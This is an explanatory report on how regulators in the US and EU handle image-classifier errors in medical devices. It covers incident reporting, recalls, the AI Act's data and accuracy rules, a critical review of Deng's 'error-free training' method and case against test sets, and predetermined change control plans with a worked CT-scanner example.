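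The letter is a complaint because it alleges a problem with the device's safety or performance. The company records it, finds out which software version the doctor used, runs the photograph through the classifier again and asks whether the doctor saw the warning. It cannot dismiss the complaint just because the fault was already on its list.

The manufacturer must then decide whether to report the case to the FDA. It has 30 calendar days to report information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A melanoma that spread during a delay in diagnosis would probably count as a serious injury, which includes life-threatening illness. The duty to report applies even if the software met its specification, and a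 report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

The rules are different for a near miss. If a dermatologist had noticed the lump the next day, nobody would have been injured, and the company would have had to report the case only if the device had malfunctioned in a way likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include claims in the label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. A company that regards misses within its stated sensitivity as normal performance may therefore not report near misses, so the argument over anomalies can determine what the FDA hears about.

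The company also has to compare the complaint with its risk file, where it had predicted six misses a year. If five doctors have already complained, the real number is probably much higher, because most misses go unnoticed. The company must repeat the risk evaluation and act if the result no longer meets its criteria.

The company could send doctors a stronger warning, issue an update that withholds negative results for more lesions, or stop clinics from using the software. Under US law, repairing or relabeling a device where it is counts as a correction, and physically taking it away counts as a removal. If the company does either to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. If it decides no report is necessary, it must keep a record of its reasons.

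A correction or removal is also a recall when the device violates the law and the FDA could take legal action over it. A software recall may therefore involve only an update or a letter. The FDA puts recalls in Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, in Class II if the harm would be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote, and in Class III if harm is unlikely. Companies start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one in the most dangerous cases.

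The FDA treats an improvement to a device as an enhancement rather than a recall if the old version complies with the law. A manufacturer that found a way to remove all of a classifier's training errors could therefore sell the improved version without recalling the old one, unless the errors made the old one unlawful. The new version might need its own authorisation, depending on the change.

### The European Medical Device Regulation

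The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes much of the same risk process legally binding. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. It must address them in the same order, first through design, then protective measures, then warnings, and tell users about residual risks. Diagnostic devices must be accurate enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy, but none of these duties requires a device to be free of errors.

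Better technology can raise the standard under the regulation, because manufacturers and notified bodies must judge risks in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most competing products could detect amelanotic melanomas, a notified body could find that the skin classifier's residual risk was no longer acceptable. But ISO 14971 describes the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced technique. A new training method would therefore have to be shown to work and become widely accepted before it changed what the regulation requires. The American 510(k) route has no equivalent requirement, since a new device can be compared with an old one.

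After the sale, the manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers do not have to report expected side-effects individually if they have documented and quantified them and watch for trends. The regulation on laboratory tests has a similar exemption for "expected erroneous results". The Medical Device Regulation has no such wording for wrong answers, so the maker of an image classifier would be unwise to assume that stating an error rate exempts it from reporting a missed cancer.

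If the company has reason to believe that its device does not comply with the regulation, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the device. It must also send users a notice explaining any corrective action it takes to prevent serious incidents.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI software that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Most image classifiers for diagnosis will therefore be high-risk.

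Article 10 requires the data used for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". "Errors" here means faults in the datasets, such as a wrong label, a corrupted file or a patient's scan under another patient's name. The sentence does not require the classifier itself to be error-free. The same article covers how developers collect, label and clean their data, and how they look for gaps and bias.

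Data errors and model errors can occur separately. If a classifier gets 30 of 10,000 correctly labeled images wrong, the errors are in the model and not the data. Suppose instead that 50 of the labels are wrong, and the developer trains a second classifier until its output matches every label. By the usual count it has no training errors, but it has learned 50 wrong answers from the kind of faulty labels that Article 10 is about. Training errors can still help with compliance, because an image that a classifier persistently gets "wrong" may have a wrong label that a doctor should check.

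Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The manufacturer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, for example through a backup. The accuracy requirements would be unnecessary if Article 10 already required a model without errors.

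For the skin classifier, the question under Article 10 would be whether 60 photographs of amelanotic melanomas were enough to represent the patients it was meant for. Under Article 15, it would be whether finding 40% of these melanomas was appropriate, which would depend on the device's purpose and safeguards, much as it does under the Medical Device Regulation.

### When the AI Act will apply to medical devices

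The high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the sentence on error-free data unchanged.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, so manufacturers still had none for judging what level of accuracy is appropriate or how free of errors the data must be.

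Devices already on the market before August 2028 do not have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. The manufacturer can also keep selling new copies of the same model under the European Union regulation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage repairs. If retraining the skin classifier counted as a significant change, the company would have to bring the whole product into line with the Act, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone. The Medical Device Regulation would still not allow it to ignore an unacceptable risk.

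The European Commission may narrow the AI Act's requirements before they apply. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where manufacturers are exempt from the Act's duties because product law already gives equal protection. The provisions it may limit include Articles 10 and 15.

In December 2025, a second proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), set out changes to the rules on medical devices and to the AI Act's list of product laws. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of that list to Section B. Most of the Act, including Articles 10 and 15, does not apply directly to Section B products, and any similar requirements must come through the product's own legislation. The Digital Omnibus made this move only for machinery.

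The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the medical device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but its concern about losing AI-specific requirements does not depend on that interest. The vote did not change the law, so in early December 2026 medical devices were still in Section A and the high-risk rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2028.

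## The position that a classifier with training errors should not be approved

All of these rules allow a manufacturer to sell a classifier while holding a list of past patients' images that the classifier still gets wrong. Deng considers this unethical. Most of Deng's April 2026 paper describes a training method, but in the discussion section Deng uses the results to argue against every biomedical image classifier trained in the usual way.

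### The argument from repeated mistakes

A classifier may misjudge an image unlike any its developer has seen. Deng calls this a "known-unknown" because everyone knows such mistakes are possible, but any particular one may never happen. A training error is a "known-known" because it has already happened. The developer has the image, the correct label and the wrong answer, and the classifier will give the same wrong answer whenever it receives that image.

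If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, is shown it by a colleague, and overlooks it again on the same scan a week later, the hospital has reason to worry, however good the radiologist's average performance is. Deng applies the same standard to software, and treats it as self-evident in healthcare on grounds of ethics, regulation, legal liability and good care.

A missed cancer harms the patient equally whether or not the software has made that mistake before. A manufacturer can hardly be blamed for a mistake it could not have foreseen, but its position is weaker if it knew of the mistake, had the right answer on file and could have corrected it. Until recently, manufacturers could reply that no training method removes every error. Deng claims that one now does, so manufacturers no longer have this excuse and standards written before the method existed are out of date.

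Deng also proposes two entries for a future patients' bill of rights. Medical AI assistants would have to be free of training errors and able to retrain to eliminate later ones. Deng includes the second right because all systems, and all people, will go on making new mistakes. Once a doctor discovers that the software missed a melanoma, that miss is a known error too. The manufacturer would add the photograph to the training set and retrain the classifier until it again classified every image in the set correctly.

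### Gradient descent tunnelling

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. *Error-free Training for Artificial Neural Network* (Deng, 2023) describes a way to continue from there, called gradient descent tunnelling.

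Suppose SGD has produced a classifier that gets 990 of 1,000 training photographs right. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the training set *D* into the 990 correctly classified photographs and the 10 misclassified ones.
2. Make an auxiliary set D̄. It contains the same 990 photographs, but a copy of a correctly classified photograph, preferably one with the same label, replaces each of the other 10. The current weights classify all of D̄ correctly, since every image in it is one they already get right.
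3. Blend the two sets using a number λ between 0 and 1: D(λ) = (1−λ)D̄ + λ*D*. The 990 photographs are the same in both sets, so they do not change. Each of the other 10 turns gradually from the copy into the original. A pixel with brightness 40 in the copy and 200 in the original has brightness 56 at λ = 0.1 and 120 at λ = 0.5.
4. Raise λ from 0 by a small step and run a few rounds of gradient descent on the blended images. If the classifier gets them all right, raise λ again. If it gets any wrong, go back, halve the step and retry. After several successes in a row, the program can take longer steps.
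5. Stop at λ = 1. The copies have now turned back into the 10 difficult photographs, and the classifier gets all 1,000 right.

The idea is to introduce the difficult images so slowly that the classifier never has to recover from an error. Deng points out that the same procedure could teach a classifier new images while preserving what it learned from the old ones, as the proposed right to retraining would require.

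Deng tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and reached 100% training accuracy with several small networks. The smallest had 15,910 adjustable numbers, about one for every four images. These are far too few to store the images, so the network must have relied on regularities in them. Deng also plotted one type of network's accuracy on MNIST's test digits, and reports that it was always higher after tunnelling than after SGD alone.

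### What the theorem establishes

Deng supports the method with a "continuation theorem". Let *T*(λ) be the map that takes any set of weights and returns the weights that an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent on D(λ) would reach after one unit of time. A minimum of the loss is a fixed point of this map, because descent leaves it where it is. The theorem assumes that, for every λ from 0 to 1:

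- there are weights *p*\*(λ) that minimise the loss on D(λ) and classify all its images correctly;
- these weights are asymptotically stable, meaning that descent from any nearby weights converges to them;
- *T*(λ) varies continuously with λ and is differentiable at *p*\*(λ).

It concludes that the weights *p*\*(λ) form a continuous path from λ = 0 to λ = 1. In the proof, Deng treats *T*(λ) as a contraction near each minimum, a map that brings points closer together. By a standard result, the fixed point of a contraction varies continuously when the map does. If the path is continuous, a small enough step in λ always keeps the old weights close enough to the new minimum for descent to reach it, so the program only has to halve its step a finite number of times.

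The first assumption includes the claim that error-free weights exist for the real training set, which is much of what a developer would like to know. Deng relies here on the universal approximation theorem of 1989. Under this theorem, a network with one large enough hidden layer can fit any finite set of images, provided no image appears twice with different labels.

The stability assumption is harder to defend. Deng writes in both papers that the error-free weights form a continuous surface. If so, descent from a neighbouring point on that surface stays there instead of converging to *p*\*(λ), so *p*\*(λ) is not asymptotically stable. The choice of loss is also a problem. The later networks use cross-entropy with softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Once such a network classifies every image correctly, enlarging its last-layer weights pushes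 the loss towards zero, but no finite weights reach zero, so the minimum that the theorem assumes does not exist.

A third problem, which Deng acknowledges, is that the theorem needs a smooth loss, but ReLU, the most common function inside neural networks, has a kink at zero. With ReLU and ordinary starting weights, the method failed on MNIST. It worked when Deng either started from much larger random weights and rescaled the outputs, or replaced ReLU with a smoother function, which also made tunnelling at least three times faster.

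The theorem therefore does not guarantee success for the networks Deng trained. The results can still be right, and anyone with the weights and the images can check them by running the classifier and counting its errors.

### Many small networks and a vote

Tunnelling becomes very slow and unreliable with more than about 50,000 images, so in the 2026 paper Deng divides the work among many small networks. Deng does this for PathMNIST, a set of 89,996 training images of tissue with nine possible labels.

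Deng divides the labels into three "classes" of three labels each. A network can answer only with one of its class's labels or with an extra label, "expat", which means that the image belongs to another class. Each class has six "groups", and each of the class's training images has one home group. Every network in a group works from a different "feature", a transformed version of the image. This model has 18 networks per group, each receiving the red, green or blue part of the image, for a total of 3 × 6 × 18 = 324 networks and about 55 million weights.

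All 324 networks classify each new image. The 18 networks in each group vote, and the label with the most votes becomes the group's answer. Each class takes the answer of its group with the largest vote. The model then compares the three classes, ignores "expat" unless all three give it, and outputs the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the lower loss decides it.

If the training has worked, all 18 networks in a training image's home group give the right label. Other groups have trained on almost none of the same images and may vote for a wrong label, but another group can match the home group's total only if all 18 of its networks give the same wrong label. Adding features makes this less likely.

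In *Toward Errorless Training ImageNet-1k*, Deng and Heath (2025) used an earlier version of the method without the expat label. They explained that the combined model could make mistakes even if every network classified its own share of the images perfectly. Deng writes that the new version can be proved to reach zero training errors, but does not give the proof. The 2026 paper also leaves the exact division of the training images to a later publication, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

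### The results on medical images

Deng trained models on all 18 MedMNIST datasets. Fifteen reached 100% accuracy on their training images. The other three contain double-labelled images, which no classifier can get entirely right because it gives identical images the same answer. They reached 100% after Deng removed those images. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy after SGD | Accuracy after tunnelling |
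|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaMNIST | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| NoduleMNIST3D | 1,158 | 100% | 100% |
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 99.986% | 100% |
| BloodMNIST | 11,959 | 99.916% | 100% |
| PathMNIST | 89,996 | 99.788% | 100% |
| ChestMNIST, one label of 14 | 78,468 | 97.012% | 99.995% |
| – without 10 double-labelled images | 78,458 | 97.016% | 100% |
| OCTMNIST | 97,477 | 96.937% | 97.019% |
| – without 2,906 double-labelled images | 94,571 | 99.725% | 100% |
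| TissueMNIST | 165,466 | 98.301% | 99.465% |
| – without 885 double-labelled images | 164,581 | 98.826% | 100% |

Ordinary SGD was enough for 11 of the 18 datasets. This is not surprising for the smaller ones, since the RetinaMNIST model, for example, has about 290 weights per training image, plenty to fit them all. Tunnelling was needed for four of the 15 complete datasets. It corrected about 190 images in PathMNIST, 10 in BloodMNIST, and one each in DermaMNIST and OrganAMNIST. It corrected the most errors in the three largest problem datasets, where, with the double-labelled images removed, it eliminated about 2,340 in ChestMNIST, 1,930 in TissueMNIST and 260 in OCTMNIST.

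Deng and Heath overstated the case when they wrote that nobody knew a method for errorless training before 2023. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved that plain SGD can find global minima of the training loss in a reasonable number of steps, if the network is large enough and the inputs are not degenerate. Deng adds a way to remove the last errors from networks much smaller than that proof requires.

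In OCTMNIST, an accuracy of 97.019% means that the model still misclassified 2,906 images after tunnelling, and Deng removed exactly 2,906. In TissueMNIST, both numbers are 885. The numbers would match if each double-labelled pair caused one unavoidable error and Deng deleted one copy from each pair, but also if some of the deleted images were ones the model had failed to learn. Deng lists the image numbers of four matching pairs in ChestMNIST but of none in the other two datasets. Since the datasets are public, a search for identical images would show which explanation is correct.

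All these figures are for training images. ChestMNIST alone includes another 11,219 validation and 22,433 test X-rays, and Deng used none of them. Deng also trained on only the first of ChestMNIST's 14 yes-or-no labels, so Deng has not shown that a model can answer all 14 without error.

Deng's networks also received small, two-dimensional images of 28 × 28 or 30 × 30 pixels. A retinal photograph of that size cannot show the smallest signs of diabetic damage. MedMNIST also offers 224 × 224 versions, which have more than 50 times as many pixels. Its makers warn that the collection is not intended for clinical use. Deng expects tunnelling to work for convolutional networks, which are common in medical imaging, but the three papers test it only on simple networks with one or two hidden layers.

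### The ImageNet result

Deng and Heath had already tried the method on ImageNet-1k, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 labels. They trained 1,360 small networks on 17 colour features, and the best combined model reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They compared this with 91.0% for the most accurate earlier model. *Toward Errorless Training ImageNet-1k*, UCCS's abstract of a talk by Heath, repeats the comparison. The two figures do not show which model is better, because the earlier model was tested on images it had not trained on, while Deng and Heath tested theirs on the 1.28 million images used to train it.

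The experiment also gives little support to tunnelling itself. The best model with tunnelling scored 98.300%, compared with 98.299% for the best model with SGD alone. Deng and Heath concede that tunnelling may not be worth the extra time on datasets with contradictory labels.

Deng and Heath suspect that such labels are why the model fell short of 100%. Their main evidence is that, when they ran the search at full strength, the networks trained on a given portion of the images either all reached 100% or all failed to, whatever colour feature they used. A pair of duplicate images with contradictory labels would have that effect, though a portion with unusually difficult images might as well. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, found incorrect labels and duplicate images in ImageNet-1k, which makes the explanation plausible. Deng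 and Heath did not search for the duplicates, but guessed that there might be about 1,400.

### The case against test sets

Deng left the MedMNIST test images unused on principle. The 2026 paper argues that once error-free training is possible, developers should stop setting images aside for testing.

A trained classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, which Deng calls Voronoi cells, and gives every image in a region the same label. The training images determine where the boundaries lie. Suppose a developer leaves one photograph of a diseased eye out of the training data, and it falls in a "healthy" region. The boundary is then wrong, and the developer had the information to correct it. If the training method can always fit one more image, Deng sees no reason to deploy the version with the worse boundary, and concludes that any model meant for practical use should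 train on all the data.

Developers usually justify test sets as a guard against overfitting, in which a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on others. Deng calls overfitting an illusion, arguing that many sets of weights fit the training images perfectly and some also fit the test images. On this view, a fall in test accuracy during training shows only that the search for weights took a poor route, and a better route would end at weights that fit both sets of images. Deng adds that nobody can properly define test data, and that an undefined concept is of little use in reasoning.

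The advice to use all the data for the final model is reasonable, because medical images are scarce and one more example of a rare disease may be useful. In 2023 Deng proposed a milder version, in which the developer uses test images to choose a good model and then trains that model on them before release.

The argument includes no way to measure how often the finished model is wrong about new patients. Some weights fit both the training and test sets, but a developer can aim for them only by training on the test images, and the next patient's image will be in neither set. Test data can also be defined well enough as images from the intended patients that were not used to set the weights. The same image can be test data for one model but not for another, just as an exam question is a fair test only for students who have not seen it.

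A regulator could accept Deng's advice about stored images and still require a trial. The manufacturer would train the classifier on all its stored images, freeze the weights, and then photograph new patients to test it, as IDx did. Without a trial, every fully trained classifier would score 100%, and a hospital would have no way to choose between them.

### What the argument supports

Deng concludes that regulators should refuse classifiers "trained by conventional methods", but the premises support a narrower rule, that regulators should refuse any classifier that still makes training errors, whatever method produced it. In Deng's own results, conventional SGD removed every training error on 11 datasets, and the argument gives no reason to refuse those models. The narrower rule may even strengthen Deng's case against manufacturers. If conventional training could often have reached zero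 training errors for years, a company that stopped early cannot say that it was waiting for a new method.

A company could comply with that narrower rule without improving its product. The software would only have to look up each image in a stored list of its training errors and their correct labels before running the same network.

A classifier in a clinic almost never receives the exact training image again. A returning patient has a new photograph taken, in different light and at a slightly different angle, so a guarantee about the stored image helps only if it extends to similar ones. Deng and Heath argue that it does to some degree, since a small change in a neural network's input causes only a small change in its output. How far from a training image the correct answer holds matters more to patients than the number of training errors, but Deng and Heath leave measuring that distance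 to future studies.

Deng's rule could also exclude the better of two devices, if a classifier with a few training errors detected more disease in a trial than one with none. Deng could answer that the manufacturer of the better classifier should use tunnelling to remove those errors. That is a good answer if the classifier still detects as much disease afterwards, but the 2026 paper contains no measurements on new images that would show whether it does.

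In calling the standards outdated, Deng cites only the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 and does not specify which recommendations are objectionable. The guidance was still a draft when Deng wrote, so it was not a current standard. Its advice on independent test data plainly conflicts with Deng's view of test sets. The FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time, so Deng could ask it to add a limit on training errors before finalizing the text.

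As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the 2026 paper or an independent replication of its results. Deng has posted weights and evaluation code for three of the 18 models (OrganAMNIST, PathMNIST and NoduleMNIST3D) and invites requests for the others. Another researcher could use these to check the training results for the three models and to run the models on MedMNIST's unused test images.

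## The position that approving a fixed model once is out of date

Deng wants manufacturers to retrain a classifier whenever a doctor discovers a new mistake. In the United States, they might need the FDA's permission before selling each retrained version. Other critics of the current rules accept that every classifier makes errors, but complain that waiting for approval makes those errors slow to correct.

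### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps the same weights until the manufacturer releases a new version, so until then it gives the same answer for the same image. An adaptive model changes its own weights as it receives new cases, so two hospitals that bought the same classifier could be using noticeably different ones a year later.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*, ask whether a regulator that has judged a medical AI product safe and effective should authorise only the version it examined or let the product keep learning. Drugs and ordinary devices seldom raise this question because they stay the same after approval.

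Babic and colleagues also warned that subtle updates to a model's parameters or new types of data could cause large and costly mistakes, according to Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*. New data can cause errors in a locked model too, since patients and scanners may change after its weights are fixed.

In a discussion paper that April, the FDA had suggested that manufacturers describe their intended updates in the original application, along with their method for making and testing them. The FDA would review both in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on AI devices two years later.

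### The case against one-time approval

A classifier's accuracy can decline even if the model doesn't change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes this to gradual shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions. For example, a hospital might start screening younger patients or buy scanners that produce sharper images than any in the training data. Retraining on recent images can compensate for such shifts and correct weaknesses that the manufacturer has known about since the first trial.

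In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect its device's safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval. Retraining can alter any of a classifier's answers, so it will often need a review. The median time for clearance in 2025 was 142 days. At that pace, a company that retrained every three months would finish its next version before the FDA had decided on the last one. Some changes qualify for a quicker form of 510(k), but the company must still prepare an application each time.

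Reformers say that the approval rules lead many companies not to update their models. In the European Union, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, and the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns of similar bottlenecks in the United States. The old model's errors then continue to affect patients, even though the company has or could build a better one.

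The law is less rigid than the phrase "one-time approval" suggests. Manufacturers can make minor changes without an application if they document them, and the FDA cleared a later version of IDx's retinal software based on data from the original trial. The complaint is about routine improvements that are large enough to need a review, but so similar to each other that the FDA could assess the method once instead of every result.

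Letting a classifier keep learning on its own would be a bigger step, and the law is one obstacle. Another is that the classifier needs the correct answer for each new image it learns from, and a screening clinic often has only the classifier's own answer. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were locked. For most image classifiers, the practical question is how easily a company may replace one locked model with another.

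### What a change control plan contains

The main answer so far is the predetermined change control plan, an optional document that a manufacturer submits with its application for a device or for a later change to one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants the list limited to a few specific changes that the company can test. The company should also state how often it will update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether all customers will get the same ones. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving performance in a subgroup that the device already covers.

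The *modification protocol* describes how the company will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company sets the pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If it compared only with the most recent version and allowed a loss of one percentage point of sensitivity each time, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points.

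The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the plan has problems that the company cannot resolve, the FDA may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. After authorisation, the company can release the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. If it departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one may be illegal.

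The guidance illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
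| Alarm software for intensive care | Fewer false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Predicting a patient's decline before it starts |

The allowed changes improve the device's performance at its existing task or let it work with more equipment. The changes in the last column give it a new task, a new kind of input or a new kind of user. By law, a plan cannot change the device's intended use. The company will generally also need a new authorisation to change the plan itself.

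The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The reissued text recommends the same three parts.

### Correcting a weakness on one type of scanner

Suppose a company has built a classifier that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. (The company and its figures are invented.) In the trial, the software detects 368 of 400 bleeds, a sensitivity of 92%. It finds only 48 of 60 bleeds (80%) on one make of scanner, the Corvin, compared with 320 of 340 (94%) on other makes. The company warns users about the weakness and submits a plan to correct it by retraining.

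Under the plan, the company will add 3,000 new Corvin scans to its training data. It will test the retrained model on scans that its developers have no access to, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The test set contains 300 bleeds from Corvin scanners, 400 bleeds from other makes, and enough scans without bleeding to measure specificity. Three neuroradiologists will decide the correct answers by majority vote, as they did in the original trial.

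The company sets three acceptance criteria:

- On Corvin scans, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 85%.
- On other makes, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must rule out a loss of more than three percentage points.
- Specificity must meet the same three-point limit on both groups of scanners.

Both versions read the same test scans. The original detects 240 of the 300 Corvin bleeds and 376 of the 400 others. The table shows two possible results for the retrained model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The retrained model meets the specificity limit in both.

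| | Retraining succeeds | Retraining fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corvin bleeds detected | 276 of 300, or 92.0% (88.4% to 94.6%) | 276 of 300, or 92.0% (88.4% to 94.6%) |
| Other bleeds that only the original detects | 6 | 16 |
| Other bleeds that only the retrained model detects | 4 | 4 |
| Change in sensitivity on other makes | −0.5 points (−2.0 to +1.0) | −3.0 points (−5.2 to −0.8) |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

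If the retraining succeeds, the company updates the label, tells users what has changed and watches for problems. The FDA also suggests that the company consider in advance when to return customers to the previous version. If the company's customers see 2,000 patients a year with bleeding on Corvin scans, the new model will detect about 240 more of them each year. Waiting 142 days for a decision would have meant missing about 93 of those patients, and reformers want to avoid such delays.

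If the retraining fails, the company must record the failure and not release the new model. It may repeat the test if the cause was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, customers keep the original version and its warning.

Refusing this update would protect most patients, even though it fixes the Corvin problem. Retraining a model to do better on some scans can make it worse on others because every scan passes through the same weights. If 15% of bleeds appear on Corvin scans, as in the trial, then among 1,000 patients with bleeding the new model would find 18 more bleeds on Corvin scanners but miss about 26 more on the others. A hospital with only Corvin scanners would still be better off with the new model. The company could have supplied it to such hospitals if the plan had allowed different versions at different sites, but doing so now requires a new application.

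A company could also keep retraining until one version happened to pass. A model whose true loss is exactly three points would pass this part of the test by luck about 2.5% of the time. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be about 22%. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but the guidance doesn't limit the number of attempts.

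A company could use Deng's tunnelling method for the retraining step in a plan like this one, as long as it kept the test scans out of the training data.

A real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed a similar procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer retrained the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original goals for overall sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set, and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was not worse than the old one in subgroups of patients, a check that could reveal a loss like the one in the CT example.

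### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 that the agency authorised in 2024 and found that 28 of them, or 16.7%, reported a plan. The final guidance on these plans came out only in December of that year, so this figure is weak evidence of the guidance's effect. A later study in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using plans. Its researchers called this a "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

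The number of authorised devices with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) has grown. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported an early count of roughly three dozen by Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* put the number at around 107 by about mid-2025. These counts are not limited to image classifiers. The 107 included PathAI's AISight Dx, a system for managing digital pathology images.

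The changes a plan covers depend on the device. The plan for Fibresolve allowed the manufacturer to retrain the diagnostic model, which is one of the kinds of change that the FDA's guidance treats as suitable.

If regulatory delay were the main reason that models stay the same, we might expect more manufacturers to have used a plan. Uncertainty about what the FDA expects may partly explain why they haven't, as the study of 2024 devices suggests. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their approaches, also warns in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that plans require extensive planning and risk analysis and can delay a product's launch. It suggests that a manufacturer could avoid this delay by adding the plan to its first application for a change.

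But a plan does not make labeled images or trials cheaper. In the CT example, the company still had to collect thousands of scans and pay neuroradiologists to read many of them. A company that cannot afford this, or sees no commercial reason to improve its product, has little use for a plan. Low uptake therefore suggests that removing delays would not be enough to keep every model up to date, though it does not show that the reformers are wrong about the delays.

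### Planned changes outside the United States

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. It exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, if the initial assessment covered them and the technical documentation describes them. An American-style plan could therefore fit within the Act.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, and that the Medical Device Regulation has no exact equivalent of a "substantial modification". A company's retrained classifier could be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act, while the company's notified body still wants to review the update under the device regulation.

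*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) argued that the Act contains another contradiction, because it exempts some continued learning but defines a modification as a change that affects compliance. The Act's final wording largely avoids this problem, because its definition of a substantial modification covers only changes not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

The European Commission's proposed device reform would add change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. This would matter more if lawmakers also moved medical devices out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act, because the Act's own exception would then no longer apply to them directly.

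The United Kingdom's device regulator, the MHRA, has also proposed adding such plans to its device rules, according to *Responsibility and Regulation*. In 2023 the MHRA, Health Canada and the FDA published five guiding principles for these plans. In August 2026 the IMDRF finalised a document with a similar purpose that covers all medical device software, not just machine learning. The IMDRF document says a plan should be limited to specific changes, manage risk, be based on evidence, keep users informed and account for the product's whole life.

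The IMDRF document is not binding, and it notes that some countries may not accept plans at all. Countries also differ on which changes need a new application. The CT company might be able to release its Corvin update in one country under a plan, in another without any application, and in a third only after a full review. Patients in the third country would have the older version until the review ended. The company would have to support both versions and keep their complaints and test results separate.

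### Unforeseen changes

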